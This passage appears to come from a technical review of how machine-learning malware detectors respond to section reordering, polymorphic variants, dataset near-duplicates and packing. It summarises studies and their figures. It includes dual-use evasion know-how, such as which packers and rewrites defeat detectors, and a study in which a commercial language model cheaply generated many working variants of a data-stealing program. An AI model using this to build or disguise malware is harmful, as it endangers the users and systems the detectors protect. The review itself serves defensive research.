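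This design should be nearly as insensitive to section order as the original. The summary g comes from max-pooling, and the formula uses a window's content but not its position. The windows are 256 bytes long and start every 64 bytes, so they overlap, and with normally aligned sections three of them straddle each border between sections. Those are the only windows outside the headers that would change if sections moved only on disk. This conclusion follows from the published design. The paper's experiments don't test it, because they measure memory, speed and accuracy on unaltered files.

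### Features, byte sequences and pictures

Two feature-based detectors with the same kind of model and the same measurements can respond differently to reordering, depending on how their features describe sections. Suppose a program has a 40 KB .text section followed by a 10 KB .data section. EMBER lists sizes by section name, so it records 40 for .text and 10 for .data in either order. Another feature set might have one column for the size of the first section and another for the size of the second. Swapping the sections would then change 40 and 10 to 10 and 40, and a decision tree that tests whether the first section is larger than 30 KB would take the other branch.

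Reordering sections should also have little effect on the n-gram model that Fleshman and colleagues tested, because it changes only the byte sequences that cross a section border or contain a corrected pointer.

Position matters much more when files are compared as pictures. The texture method of Nataraj and colleagues shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, divides it into a four-by-four grid and computes 20 texture numbers for each cell, or 320 per file. It compares each cell only with the cell in the same position in the other file. In a simplified version with four horizontal bands and one number per band, a file with a distinctive section at the top might score (1, 0, 0, 0), and the same file with that section at the bottom would score (0, 0, 0, 1). The distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. An unrelated file that scores (0.5, 0, 0, 0) is only 0.5 away from the original, so the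 method would rank it as closer to the original than the reordered file is.

Convolutional networks tolerate reordering better, because their filters slide across the picture and can respond to a texture in a new place. Their later layers may still give different weight to the top and the bottom, which would reduce this tolerance. The pixel to the right of another is the next byte in the file, but the pixel below is a whole row further on, which can be hundreds of bytes. Raff and colleagues object that a network for pictures therefore relates bytes at fixed distances that have no meaning in a program. Moving a section preserves most of these relationships inside it, since bytes that were one row apart stay one row apart, but changes them where the section meets new neighbours.

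*Malware Classification Based on Image Segmentation* (2024) argues that reordering sections, or padding them with redundant data, could defeat methods that classify an image of the whole file. It proposes splitting the image into sections and classifying those, so that the overall layout matters less. This depends on identifying the sections correctly, which could be difficult in files with unusual section names or damaged headers.

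### What the few experiments measured

A direct test would reorder the sections of working malicious and benign programs, change nothing else, confirm that the programs still run, and compare the detector's verdicts before and after. Neither of the MalConv papers reports such a test, nor do Nataraj and colleagues, but two other studies come closer.

Da Silva and Pamplona Segundo reordered the sections of real malware, but only in the training data. They trained five classifiers to identify the malware families in Malimg: the 2011 texture method, MalConv and three networks that shrink every file to 10,000 bytes. They mainly wanted to know whether training on reordered files would prepare a classifier for a different attack, which inserts extra data into a file. All five classifiers did slightly better on test files altered this way, though the gains appear only in charts and the classifiers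 remained vulnerable. This suggests that varied layouts in training are useful. The experiment doesn't show how often a classifier changes its answer when a test file's sections move, because the test files contained new data and kept their original sections in the same order.

They also tested a large image network, Inception-V3, and one side result was that a single added section did equal harm at a random place in the file and at the end. An addition at the end leaves the existing sections where they were, while one in the middle pushes everything after it further along, so the extra displacement seems to have done no harm. But the added sections were small compared with the files, so the shift was much smaller than swapping two large sections would cause. The network made more mistakes when they split the same amount of added data among several places, which may mean that the layout matters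 once it changes enough.

Da Silva and Pamplona Segundo repeated their experiments as a detection task by adding benign programs from a clean copy of Windows 10. The inserted data then had almost no effect. They suspect that the classifiers had learned to tell Microsoft's programs from everyone else's, so they don't take the result as evidence of robustness. Raff and colleagues avoided training on a similar collection for the same reason.

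The other study, *Robustness of CNN-based malware byteplot classification under standard image transformations* (Tănăsescu, 2026), is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology. Tănăsescu trained the image network ResNet18 on pictures of disabled malware from 12 families and two classes of benign programs. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was at least 99.95%. To imitate section reordering, Tănăsescu flipped the test pictures upside down, and acknowledges that this is an imperfect substitute. Swapping two sections with rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 gives 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3. Flipping the picture gives 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, which also reverses the rows within each section and puts the headers at the bottom, and a file arranged that way would not run.

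Tănăsescu reports that the effect of flipping the pictures depended heavily on the direction of the flip, and attributes this to the vertical arrangement of sections in them. Including distorted pictures in the training data restored much of the lost accuracy. The network evidently used the layout of the picture, but a flip disrupts that layout far more than reordering sections would, so these results can't be used to estimate the effect of reordering in real files.

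Attacks that move smaller pieces of code have had larger effects. Da Silva and Pamplona Segundo describe work by Lucas and colleagues, who rewrote some instructions and moved others between sections. This fooled three neural networks more than 80% of the time in some scenarios. Unlike section reordering, these changes alter the code itself.

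## Do detectors recognise polymorphic variants of malware they have seen?

Most researchers test this by holding back some files from known malware families during training and checking whether the model recognises them afterwards. A few instead generate new variants of malware the model has already seen and test it on those. In large tests, learned detectors catch around 95% of held-out files, but their results on generated variants range from a moderate drop in accuracy to missing every file. One reason for the difference is that many held-out files are almost identical to files in the training data.

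### How much the members of a family differ

In *On Malware Diversity and Similarity*, a doctoral thesis at Eurecom, Vitale (2025) measured how much malware varies within a family, using 66,160 Windows programs from 743 families, with at most 100 files per family. Vitale split each program into 12 components, such as the individual headers, the section where execution starts, the resources and the overlay, which is data appended after the last section. Vitale counted a component as shared if it was byte-for-byte identical in at least 75% of the pairs of files in the family.

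In 454 families, no component met that standard, which is strict because a single changed byte makes a whole section count as different. When Vitale instead used a fuzzy hash, which gives similar fingerprints to similar data, only about 20 families had nothing in common. But the fuzzy hash also treated small headers as similar when important fields differed. The number of families with no resemblance that a learned detector could use is probably between these two counts.

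Other files barely differed. Once Vitale removed the overlays, 18,315 files, more than a quarter of the collection, were identical to at least one other file. In 37 families the overlay was the only component that varied. In another family the samples differed only in one 32-byte string, and in another only in the version numbers in a header. Changes this small should hardly affect a feature-based detector, but an overlay can matter more. The median overlay added 73% to the size of the program, which would change the byte counts and leave less of a fixed-size image for the rest of the file.

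Packing explains less of this variety than one might expect. Signature-based tools found packing in 40.1% of the files in the 454 families whose members have nothing in common, and in 38.4% of the files in the other families. Vitale could trace the differences to a single cause in only 95 families.

Some of the apparent variety came from incomplete files. Vitale found that they made up 3.6% of the data before cleaning, probably because of errors during collection or transfer. In the spybot family, 80 samples were the same program cut off at different points. All 80 have different hashes, so a researcher who removed only exact duplicates would keep them all.

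### What near-copies do to a test score

A random split puts some near-copies in the training data and others in the test data. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) distinguishes this from duplication within either set. Earlier experiments that it reviews found that duplicates within the training data bias the model, and duplicates within the test data make the score depend too heavily on a few programs. When copies of the same program are in both sets, the model can get test files right by remembering their copies from training.

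The effect on accuracy is easy to write down. Let q be the share of test files with a near-copy in the training data, L the accuracy on those files and C the accuracy on the rest. The reported accuracy is

A = qL + (1 − q)C

If half the test files have near-copies in the training set, and the model is right on 99% of those files but only 81% of the others, its overall accuracy is 90%. The 81% is a better guide to its accuracy on a truly new variant.

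Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, looked for near-copies in ten collections of malware pictures. They computed a 64-bit fingerprint of each picture's appearance and counted two pictures as near-copies if their fingerprints differed in at most four bits. They then trained an image network, ResNet-50, on seven of the collections, first with a random split and then with only one picture from each group of near-copies:

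| Collection | What the network identifies | Test pictures with a near-copy in training | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, near-copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | Windows malware family | 33% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Dumpware10 | Malware family, from memory dumps | 14.6% | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| MaleVis | Windows malware family | 50.6% | 96.4% | 90.3% |
| Virus-MNIST | Group assigned by clustering software | not measured | 92.3% | 87.1% |
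| AndroDex | Benign or malicious Android app | 44.3% | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| MalNet-Tiny | Type of Android malware | 36.2% | 78.7% | 70.3% |
| MOTIF | Windows malware family | not measured | 63.4% | 52.9% |

The near-copy shares for Dumpware10, MaleVis and MalNet-Tiny come from the splits their creators published, which other researchers also use. The drops in accuracy for Malimg and Dumpware10 are small enough to be chance. On the other five collections, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points. Removing near-copies also shrinks the training set, so to check whether that caused the drops, Larson and Leach put back the extra copies that didn't resemble a test picture. Accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the lower figure. The networks had scored higher on the random split because they had trained on near-copies of some test pictures.

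Removing near-copies from Malimg made almost no difference, although a third of its test pictures had them, probably because the remaining pictures are nearly as easy. Gibert and colleagues found that simple fixed traits identify most of the families in this collection, and a network can use those traits whether or not it has seen a near-copy. Removing near-copies also left three families with too few distinct pictures to appear in the test, including Yuner.A, which has 800 pictures in the full collection.

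Checking file hashes does not catch every duplicate image, because different files can produce the same image. In MaleX, a collection of more than a million Windows programs with no repeated hashes, 13.3% of the images are identical to at least one other. Of these, 17,317 belong to groups that include both malware and benign programs. An image-based detector has to give identical images the same verdict, so it can't classify all 17,317 correctly.

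Near-copies seem to matter much less for feature-based detectors. Larson and Leach compared pictures of the MOTIF files with the EMBER measurements of the same files. Near-copies made up 19.7% of the pictures but only 2.2% of the rows of measurements, and removing them did not reduce the feature-based model's accuracy. That model named the right family for 73.9% of files, compared with 63.6% for the image network. A later version of MalConv scored 48.2%, but it was trained on fewer than 3,000 files and normally needs at least 100,000.

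Malware samples from different families can also look alike. In *Family Ties*, Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues grouped 79,993 malware samples using 11 common similarity measures and examined the groups that mixed families. For two popular fuzzy hashes, shared packers, installers and archive tools could account for up to 45% of the mixed groups. Samples from 12 families used the same template for self-extracting 7-Zip archives and differed only in the overlay. Harmless software also uses these tools, so a detector that flags any file resembling known malware risks false alarms.

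### Known families and new ones

*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) is the largest controlled study of held-out samples. It used 118,111 Windows programs. The training set had 67,000 malicious files (100 from each of 670 families) and 16,611 benign ones. A harder test used 18,000 files from 1,500 other families and 16,500 malicious files that antivirus products had given only generic names.

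The study's models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. One used static features, one used dynamic features recorded while each program ran for up to five minutes, and one used both. The study did not include neural networks.

| Test | Static features | Dynamic features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known families: F1 for detection | 0.957 | 0.926 | 0.948 |
| Known families in which the model caught every sample | 242 of 670 | 465 of 670 | 450 of 670 |
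| New families: detection rate | 81.5% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| Malware with only generic names: detection rate | 94.3% | 80.5% | 98.5% |

On known families, the static model scored best by the usual measure and caught about 96% of the malware, but it missed at least one sample in 428 families, nearly two-thirds of the total. The dynamic model missed more malware overall, but in fewer families. An attacker needs only one variant to get through, so the number of families with no misses may be the more useful figure. The scores for known families also imply that the static model flagged roughly 4% to 5% of benign files, far too many for an antivirus product.

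The static model's detection rate fell to 81.5% on new families. Dambra and colleagues attribute this to the model's most important features, which were short byte sequences. These work rather like signatures, identifying known malware precisely but generalising less well to unfamiliar code. Behavioural features generalised better, although the dynamic model did worse than the static one on the files with generic names.

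This weakness did not show up in tests on held-out samples from known families. When Dambra and colleagues trained the static model on only 70 families, its F1 on such samples was about 0.96, the same as with 670 families, but it detected just 55.6% of malware from new families. A paper that tests a few dozen families can therefore report an excellent score for a detector that misses nearly half of the malware from other families. Training on an uneven mix of families, many represented by a single file, had a similar effect, with an F1 of 0.961 on known families and 65.3% detection of new ones. That training set also had less than a third as much malware, so the unevenness may be only part of the cause.

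The static model caught 88.5% of viruses in the strict sense (malware that attaches itself to other programs), the lowest rate among 13 classes. Each infected file combines the virus with a different harmless program, so members of the same family can have little in common and contain a lot of benign content.

Dambra and colleagues also compared each family's accuracy with the share of its files that were packed, and found practically no correlation (0.015 for detection). Because the split was random, most families presumably had the same packers in the training and test files. The result suggests that familiar packers do little to stop detectors recognising variants, but it does not show what would happen with a new packer.

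Near-copies may have raised the scores on known families. This collection supplied most of the files in Vitale's thesis, including nearly all the truncated ones, and a random split would have put near-copies in both the training and test data. The MOTIF comparison suggests that the effect on feature-based models is small, but it tested family naming rather than malware detection.

Splitting files by date gives a more realistic test. Joyce and colleagues trained their EMBER2024 model on files from 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12, where it detected 94.48% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. They conclude that the model detects new versions of existing families well. That seems plausible, but they removed near-copies only among files from the same week, so a program that circulated for months could appear in both sets. Twelve large families also account for 34% of the malware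 in the dataset.

Joyce and colleagues also assembled a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first but several flagged in a new scan at least a month later. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alerts that are correct and a perfect detector scores 1. The model scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set, 0.899 on malware from 75 families absent from training, and 0.572 on the challenge set.

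Part of that fall occurs because precision drops when malware is rarer. The ordinary test had equal numbers of malicious and benign files, whereas the challenge test had about 48 benign files for each malicious one. But the challenge files are also harder to classify, since the model did much better on the new-family test, which had about 112 benign files for each malicious one. The model also scored a random benign file as more suspicious than a random malicious one more often with the challenge set (4.6% of the time) than in the ordinary test (0.3%), and this measure does not depend on the ratio of benign to malicious files.

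The challenge set shows that a learned model has trouble with many of the same files as antivirus products. The set does not test polymorphism alone, because the files that antivirus products missed may be disguised variants of old malware or entirely new malware.

### Variants generated for the test

Researchers can test whether a detector recognises variants by changing malware from its training data. The n-gram model and MalConv still detected malware after nearly all the small random edits that Fleshman and colleagues made.

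More thorough rewriting has a larger effect. AndroDex contains each Android app before and after an obfuscator rewrote its code without changing its behaviour. Larson and Leach trained an image network on pictures of the originals and tested it on the rewritten versions of the same apps. Its accuracy at telling benign from malicious apps fell from 92.8% to 79.2%. No rewritten app produced exactly the same picture as an original, so the network must have learned something that survives rewriting.

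Catalano, Chezzi and colleagues, in *Deceiving AI-based Malware Detection through Polymorphic Attacks*, report a far worse outcome. They trained three widely used image networks to detect malware, separately for Linux and Windows. They then generated 591 Linux variants and 487 Windows variants of malware from the training sets, and tested the networks on those. Next they added these variants to the training data, retrained the networks and tested them on a second generation:

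| Files | Network | Accuracy on ordinary test files | Variants missed | Second-generation variants missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | VGG16 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Linux | ResNet50v2 | 99.6% | 100% | 95.4% |
| Linux | InceptionV3 | 99.4% | 100% | 68.9% |
| Windows | VGG16 | 86.8% | 99.6% | 9.0% |
| Windows | ResNet50v2 | 89.3% | 93.4% | 99.6% |
| Windows | InceptionV3 | 86.7% | 97.5% | 31.8% |

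These results refute any general claim that image networks recognise malware regardless of its form. The networks had trained on the original of every variant, which should have made the task easier, but they detected none of the Linux variants.

However, the variants also contained content from harmless programs, and Catalano and colleagues did not test the effect of this separately from the effect of changing the malware's appearance. The networks may have failed because they could no longer recognise the malicious part, because the harmless part looked familiar, or both. On the Linux variants, all three networks scored "benign" more than 0.99 above "malicious" on average, close to the maximum possible lead. This hints that the harmless content played a role, but neural networks can also be very confident about unfamiliar inputs. The variants also concealed the original code, as a packer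 does, so the experiment resembles a test on an unknown packer as much as a test on lightly altered copies.

Retraining helped some networks and not others. VGG16 went from missing almost every Windows variant to missing 9%, yet it still missed every Linux variant. ResNet50v2 did slightly worse on Windows after retraining than before. With three networks and one training run reported for each, there is no obvious pattern. The conditions favoured the defender, who had hundreds of examples of the attack to learn from. (Training on altered files as a general defence raises further questions, which a later section covers.)

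The 9% is also hard to interpret without a false positive rate. The variant tests contained no benign files, so a network that labelled everything malicious would have had a perfect score. VGG16's overall accuracy on Windows implies that it flagged about 14% of benign files even before retraining, compared with 5% to 7% for the other two networks. (The paper's own figures for VGG16 on benign Windows files repeat the Linux ones, apparently by mistake.) If retraining made VGG16 more likely to flag anything that resembled the variants, it may also have started to flag more of the harmless programs that share content with them, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

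Catalano and colleagues suggest that networks that score better on ordinary files are more vulnerable to this attack. The Linux results are consistent with this, but on Windows the most accurate network, ResNet50v2, missed the fewest variants before retraining. The Linux networks might instead have scored well on ordinary files because that test was easy. The malware came from an online repository and the benign files from installed systems, so a network could score well by learning to tell the two sources apart, as da Silva and Pamplona Segundo suspected of their own detectors.

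### Malware rewritten by language models

Language models could make thorough rewriting easy, because they can write the same program afresh for each copy. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware in active operations that uses AI to change its behaviour while running. By May 2026, attackers were moving towards using generative models on an industrial scale, according to the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). These reports show that the threat is real, but measuring its effect on detection requires a controlled experiment.

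In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, to write the same data-stealing program many times in Lua, a scripting language. They kept only the versions that passed tests of their behaviour. When they told the model to avoid its earlier designs, the versions varied so much that a standard clustering method left at least 88% of them ungrouped for three of the program's four parts. Each working program cost between $0.41 and $0.73.

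The researchers also tested seven small models that run on an ordinary computer, asking them to rewrite just one part of the program. Only the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced working code with any regularity, succeeding in 5.1% of 2,480 attempts. Much larger models are also free to download, so an attacker might do better than this without a commercial service.

Despite this variety, a single static signature matched every version. The model had rewritten the inside of each part but left the connections between the parts unchanged, and the signature looked for those connections. This is encouraging for defenders, but it depends on how the experiment divided up the task. Hortea and colleagues warn that malware written as a single piece could be harder to catch. Their programs were also scripts, stored as readable text, whereas the detectors in this report examine compiled Windows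 programs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether MalConv or an EMBER model would find a similar fixed trait in a rewritten Windows program.

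## What does packing leave for a classifier to learn from?

Some learned detectors score well on packed files, even though a packer hides most of a program's content. Researchers had long assumed that a static detector could do little with such files except guess or treat all packing as malicious. Aghakhani and colleagues ran twelve experiments to explain the high scores. They found that a model learns to treat packing as a sign of malware if the two are correlated in its training data. They also found that packers leave traces of the original file, which a carefully trained model can use to tell packed malware from packed benign software. These traces vary from packer to packer and often have little to do with what the program does, so the model becomes unreliable on packers that were not in its training data.

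### The files and the models

The experiments needed files labelled both as malicious or benign and as packed or unpacked. Aghakhani and colleagues started with 85,984 Windows programs from 2017, some from a security vendor and the rest from EMBER. They dropped 4,113 because the verdicts on them conflicted. The verdicts came from the vendor's sandbox, a majority vote of seven antivirus products and, for the EMBER files, the dataset's own labels. They counted a file as packed if packing was detected by either of two tools that run the program or any of several that search for known signatures.

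After the researchers excluded more files, such as DLLs and doubtful cases, 50,724 remained in what they call the wild dataset. It has 33,681 packed malicious programs, 12,647 packed benign ones and 4,396 unpacked benign ones, but no unpacked malware. The tools had found no packing in 5,752 malicious files, but when the researchers examined 20 by hand, 18 contained unpacking code, so they left out the whole group.

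They then put the wild files through nine commercial or free packers and a tenth that they built. The lab dataset has 341,444 files, of which 50,723 come from the tenth packer. None of the first nine packers could process every program. More than nine in ten of the original files were already packed, so most of the lab files probably have at least two layers of packing.

The models received 56,543 measurements of each file, covering header fields, section properties, imported libraries and functions, readable strings, six-byte sequences, short sequences of processor instructions, file size and entropy. They also received data from the Rich header, an undocumented part of many PE files that records the compiler and components used to build the program.

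The results below are for random forests unless stated otherwise. In most experiments the researchers used equal numbers of malicious and benign files, trained on 70% of them, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits. They report that MalConv and support vector machines (SVMs), an older type of classifier, showed similar trends, and that the random forest was usually the most accurate.

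### Packing bias

Aghakhani and colleagues first trained a model on 3,956 packed malicious programs and 3,956 unpacked benign ones, a mix a researcher might end up with by collecting benign files without considering packing. On new files of the same two kinds, the model missed 3.8% of the malware and flagged 2.6% of the benign programs. It also flagged 23.4% of packed benign programs, an error rate that a test set without such programs would not have revealed.

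This model had learned more than the difference between packed and unpacked files, since it classified three-quarters of the packed benign programs as benign. The bias was far stronger in the lab dataset, where a model trained without packed benign software flagged 99.76% of the benign programs packed with the lab packers. The malware in its training data had been packed with the same packers, which leave their own marks. For instance, Anderson and Roth note that UPX creates sections called UPX0 and UPX1.

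Two of the paper's authors had already shown how the bias grows. Balzarotti and Vigna (2018), in *When Malware Is Packing Heat*, trained models on 5,173 malicious programs and 5,173 unpacked benign ones, and varied how much of the malware was packed:

| Packed share of the training malware | Accuracy | Packed benign software flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 93.8% | 20.0% |
| 25% | 94.1% | 29.9% |
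| 50% | 94.5% | 35.4% |
| 75% | 95.5% | 34.6% |
| 95% | 96.1% | 49.7% |
| 100% | 96.8% | 52.5% |

Including 258 packed files among the 5,173 malicious training files almost tripled the false positive rate on packed benign software. The accuracy figures don't reflect this, presumably because the test set contained no packed benign programs. Accuracy even rose slightly as the bias got worse, because packing became a more reliable way to distinguish malicious from benign training files.

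Including packed benign software does not solve the problem if it comes from different packers than the malware, because a model can easily recognise individual packers. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the packer used on each lab file, and its precision and recall were at least 99.99% for all nine packers. The identification tools that Zhong and colleagues tested did much worse, but they had to handle any packer they encountered, whereas this classifier had thousands of examples of each. Packers also leave similarities in program structure. *PackHero* (2025), a paper on a packer identification tool, reports that files from the same packer have identical or similar portions in their call graphs, which map which functions call which.

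To see whether a malware detector would take this shortcut, Aghakhani and colleagues trained models on benign files from four of the packers and malicious files from the other five, then tested them with the packers swapped. Across all 126 possible choices of four packers, accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, while guessing would have scored 50%. The models had learned which packers went with which label, so the swap made most of their predictions wrong.

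Real collections rarely separate packers so neatly between malicious and benign files, but they do separate them partly. Of the 48 packers that left traces in the wild dataset, 13 appeared only in malicious files. In the data Dambra and colleagues used, packing also varied by malware family, with 99% of samples packed in some families and none in others. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) still describes training datasets as biased, with packing much more common among the malicious samples.

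How useful packing is as a shortcut for detecting malware depends on the collection. *Unpacking Packed Malware* (Vigna, 2017) reports unpacking at run time in 37% of recent malware but only 6% of benign software. If both classes were equally common in that collection, 86% of packed files would be malicious, compared with 51% to 60% in the four counts given earlier. A model trained on such files would gain a lot from learning to detect packing.

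Training on packed benign software from the same packers as the malware reduces false positives on packed files. When Aghakhani and colleagues gradually replaced unpacked benign programs with packed ones in the lab dataset, the false positive rate on packed files fell from 99.76% to 16.03%. With no unpacked files left in training, the model flagged 12.24% of all the benign test files and missed 11.16% of the malware. In a similar experiment on the wild dataset, the false positive rate on unpacked programs rose from 3.18% to 16.24% as packed files replaced unpacked ones in the benign half of the training data. A detector therefore needs both packed and unpacked benign programs in its training data.

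### What survives packing

These results surprised the researchers, because a model trained on equal numbers of benign and malicious files from each packer would have had nothing to learn from if packing hid everything. To measure how much information each packer leaves, they trained nine models, each on files from a single packer, so that the packer couldn't give away the label. The models flagged 3.5% to 9.9% of benign files and missed 2.7% to 8.9% of malware. Even the lowest false positive rate is 35 times the 0.1% that many detection tasks require, but the models clearly did better than chance.

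Next they trained models on one type of measurement at a time, which showed where the information came from:

- **Header fields** gave over 90% accuracy with every packer. In eight of the nine cases the most useful one was the size of the program's initialised data, meaning variables that have a value from the start.
- **Section measurements**, such as sizes and entropy, gave 91.2% to 96.7%.
- **The Rich header** survived intact in five packers, while the other four removed it from 70% to 80% of files. With one of the packers that keep it, this header alone gave 89.0% accuracy.
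- **Imports** survived in part with six packers. UPX keeps one imported function from each library that the original program used, and a model that received only imported functions was right 89.1% of the time on UPX files.
- **Instruction sequences** were useless with three packers, where accuracy was about 50%, and gave 65.8% to 89.0% with the other six.

Many packers also leave the headers of a program's resources readable, including those of .CAB files (a Microsoft archive format), while encrypting the contents. This helps to explain why six-byte sequences were among the most useful measurements overall, since some of the useful ones came from parts of the file that the packer had left alone. Raff and Nicholas call this result counter-intuitive; one would expect packing to scramble such sequences.

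What a classifier learns from packed files need not reflect what the programs do. In the wild dataset, byte sequences from .CAB headers appear in 6,717 benign programs and 1,269 malicious ones, or about 39% and 4% of each class. A model can therefore gain accuracy by treating an embedded archive as a sign that a program is harmless. This pattern reflects which files were collected. An archive does not make a program safe, and a malware writer could include one. The lab dataset exaggerates the pattern because it contains each program several times, packed in different ways. About 31% of its benign files and 1% of its malicious ones have these headers.

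The same measurement can even point in opposite directions. Malware had more initialised data than benign software after five of the packers, but less after three others. Imports can reverse in the same way. RegCloseKey is an ordinary Windows function that closes an entry in the system's settings database. With one packer, 53% of malicious files and 16% of benign ones still import it. With UPX, the figures are 16% and 29%. A model trained on the first packer could learn that this import suggests malware, and then apply the rule to UPX files, where it suggests the opposite. (Part of the difference may come from the packers having processed different subsets of the programs.)

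Image-based detectors may rely on similar accidents. Qaiser and colleagues write that packed malware in their images tends to look like uniform noise, while packed benign software, such as installers and archives, shows more structured patterns. They present this difference as useful to a detector, and it may well be on their test files. But it reflects how people packed the two groups of programs, so a malware writer could presumably avoid the noisy pattern by switching to an ordinary installer tool.

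Detectors that depend on a single kind of evidence also keep some accuracy. *Delphi Scanner* (2026) describes a detector based on imported functions, which in a packed file are usually just the few that the unpacking routine needs. Its detection rate was 5.08 percentage points lower on packed variants than on unpacked ones. That is a small drop for a detector that loses most of its input, but a detection rate can also stay high because the detector treats a short import list as a sign of malware, and it would then tend to flag packed benign programs too.

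Evidence that isn't tied to behaviour is also easier to fake. When Aghakhani and colleagues tried to mislead a model, they got 2,483 of 2,494 malicious files past it, although it had detected all of them beforehand. They had trained the model on a balanced mixture of packers, so packing bias was not the cause.

### Packers missing from the training data

A model trained on the right packers can do reasonably well, but malware writers often use custom ones. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this in three ways, shown here below the single-packer results for comparison. The ranges cover the nine real packers:

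| Training files | Test files | Benign files flagged | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One packer | The same packer | 3.5–9.9% | 2.7–8.9% |
| Eight lab packers | The ninth packer | 5.2–83.1% | 2.0–4.5% |
| Wild dataset | One lab packer at a time | 43.4–100% | 0–1.7% |
| Lab dataset | Packed files from the wild dataset | 7.3% | 41.8% |

In the withheld-packer tests, each model trained on 83,760 files from eight packers. For six of the nine withheld packers, the false positive rate was between 5.2% and 17.4%, not much higher than in the single-packer tests. For the other three, it was 43.7%, 47.5% and 83.1%. So a model can sometimes apply what it has learned to a new packer, but nobody could have predicted which packers would produce high false positive rates.

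Almost all of the models' errors were false alarms. The most important features were byte sequences from .CAB headers, which the model had learned to associate with benign programs. With two of the three difficult packers, relatively few of the benign files contained these headers. The third packer strips out version information, another part of the resources that the model relied on. The false alarms occurred because the model classified files as malicious when these signs of a benign program were missing.

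Removing all byte sequences from the training data made this problem worse for seven of the nine packers, and in one case raised the false positive rate from 17.4% to 70.1%. Much of the model's accuracy therefore depends on the traces that survive packing, even though they also cause errors.

The packers that cause errors also vary by model. On one withheld packer, the random forest flagged 7.3% of benign files and the SVM flagged 61.3%. MalConv's accuracy on withheld packers was only 52% to 61%, barely better than guessing. The comparison is unfair, however, because MalConv's designers trained it on 400,000 files, 20 to 30 times more than it had here. The next section covers deep networks trained on more data.

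Training on the wild dataset shows that a model may fail to use traces that would have helped it. The model's best accuracy on any lab packer was 78.2%, and it flagged at least 43% of benign files for every packer. Five of these packers leave the Rich header in place. On files from those five, a model trained on the Rich header alone had a false positive rate of 8.4% to 32.4%, compared with 43.4% to 99.3% for the model trained on all the measurements. The full model had relied on signals that worked better on the wild files but were lost in the lab files. The Rich header did not help with the other four packers, where the model trained on it flagged practically every benign program.

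When the researchers trained on lab files and tested on packed files from the wild, the errors went the other way, with the model missing 41.84% of the malware and flagging 7.27% of the benign programs. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 41.98%, but the results section and the slides by Aghakhani and colleagues both give 41.84%.) This is probably the most worrying result for a defender, since a detector has to deal with files from the wild. The signature tools recognised a packer in only 9,448 of the wild files, about a fifth of the packed ones, which fits the researchers' view that malware writers prefer their own packers.

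The true miss rate on new malware could be higher still. The lab files are repacked copies of the wild ones, and the paper does not mention keeping all versions of a program on the same side of the train-test split. If the model trained on repacked copies of its test files, it had an advantage it would not have against a new program. The same concern applies to the withheld-packer tests, where a program could appear in training under eight packers and in the test under the ninth.

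Raff and Nicholas interpret the study fairly positively, as showing that models can separate benign from malicious files even when the contents are packed, provided that the packers "are not too novel" and the training data properly reflects them. That is accurate, but it is hard to collect training data that properly reflects the packers when the attacker chooses them.

### When the packer hides everything

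Aghakhani and colleagues used the tenth packer to test what happens when almost nothing of the original program survives packing. This packer encrypts the entire program, and the files it produces differ only in size, entropy and the contents of the encrypted data. The researchers trained a model on 23,858 of these files, half of them malicious, and tested it on another 10,226.

The classifier was right 72.67% of the time even though the programs were encrypted, largely because benign programs in the wild dataset are larger on average than malicious ones. Encryption preserves that difference, and a larger encrypted block also raises the entropy of the whole file. When the researchers removed file size and entropy, accuracy fell to 56.85%. They attribute the remaining advantage to having picked the byte sequences and strings from a collection with about twice as much malware as benign software.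 When they picked them again from a balanced set of encrypted files, accuracy was 50%.

With equal numbers of malicious and benign files, accuracy is

A = ½(1 + D − F)

where D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. If a model can't tell the two kinds apart, it flags the same share of each, so D = F and A is 50% wherever the operator sets the threshold. The operator can choose to block every file from such a packer or allow every file, but the model offers no way to separate them.

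A packed file still contains the information, since the program has to be able to decrypt itself, but a classifier that counts byte sequences and reads headers can't perform the decryption. This applies to packers designed to hide everything. Most of the nine real packers leave a good deal behind, but a malware writer could use a more thorough one.

### Antivirus products that react to packing

Antivirus companies were dealing with this problem long before they sold learned detectors. The compression program WinRAR can create archives that unpack themselves. Its developer stopped using UPX to compress the module that unpacks them because of many false alarms, according to the release notes quoted in Virus Bulletin's *The false positive disaster* (2005). Such decisions protect the developer's users, but they also leave less packed benign software in circulation, which makes packing look more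 suspicious.

Virus Bulletin's *Exepacker blacklisting* (2007) describes a vendor that blacklisted packers that had never been publicly released, and reports that this had never caused a false positive. The vendor did not blacklist packers that legitimate software commonly uses, including UPX and Themida. An analyst who writes rules by hand can make such exceptions deliberately, but a learned model makes them only if its training data contains enough packed benign software.

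In 2013, researchers tested how antivirus products treated packed Windows system files. Balzarotti and Vigna give the results for 16,663 packed files made from 7,983 originals with four packers. A file counted as a false positive if at least ten products on VirusTotal flagged it. The false positive rate was zero for UPX and 72.8%, 98.7% and 99.9% for the other three packers. According to Vigna, no product had flagged the originals. When he repeated the test in 2017 with ten benign programs and a commercial packer, on average a quarter of 64 products flagged each packed program. He cautions that products on VirusTotal do not run in their most effective configuration, so customers may see fewer mistakes.

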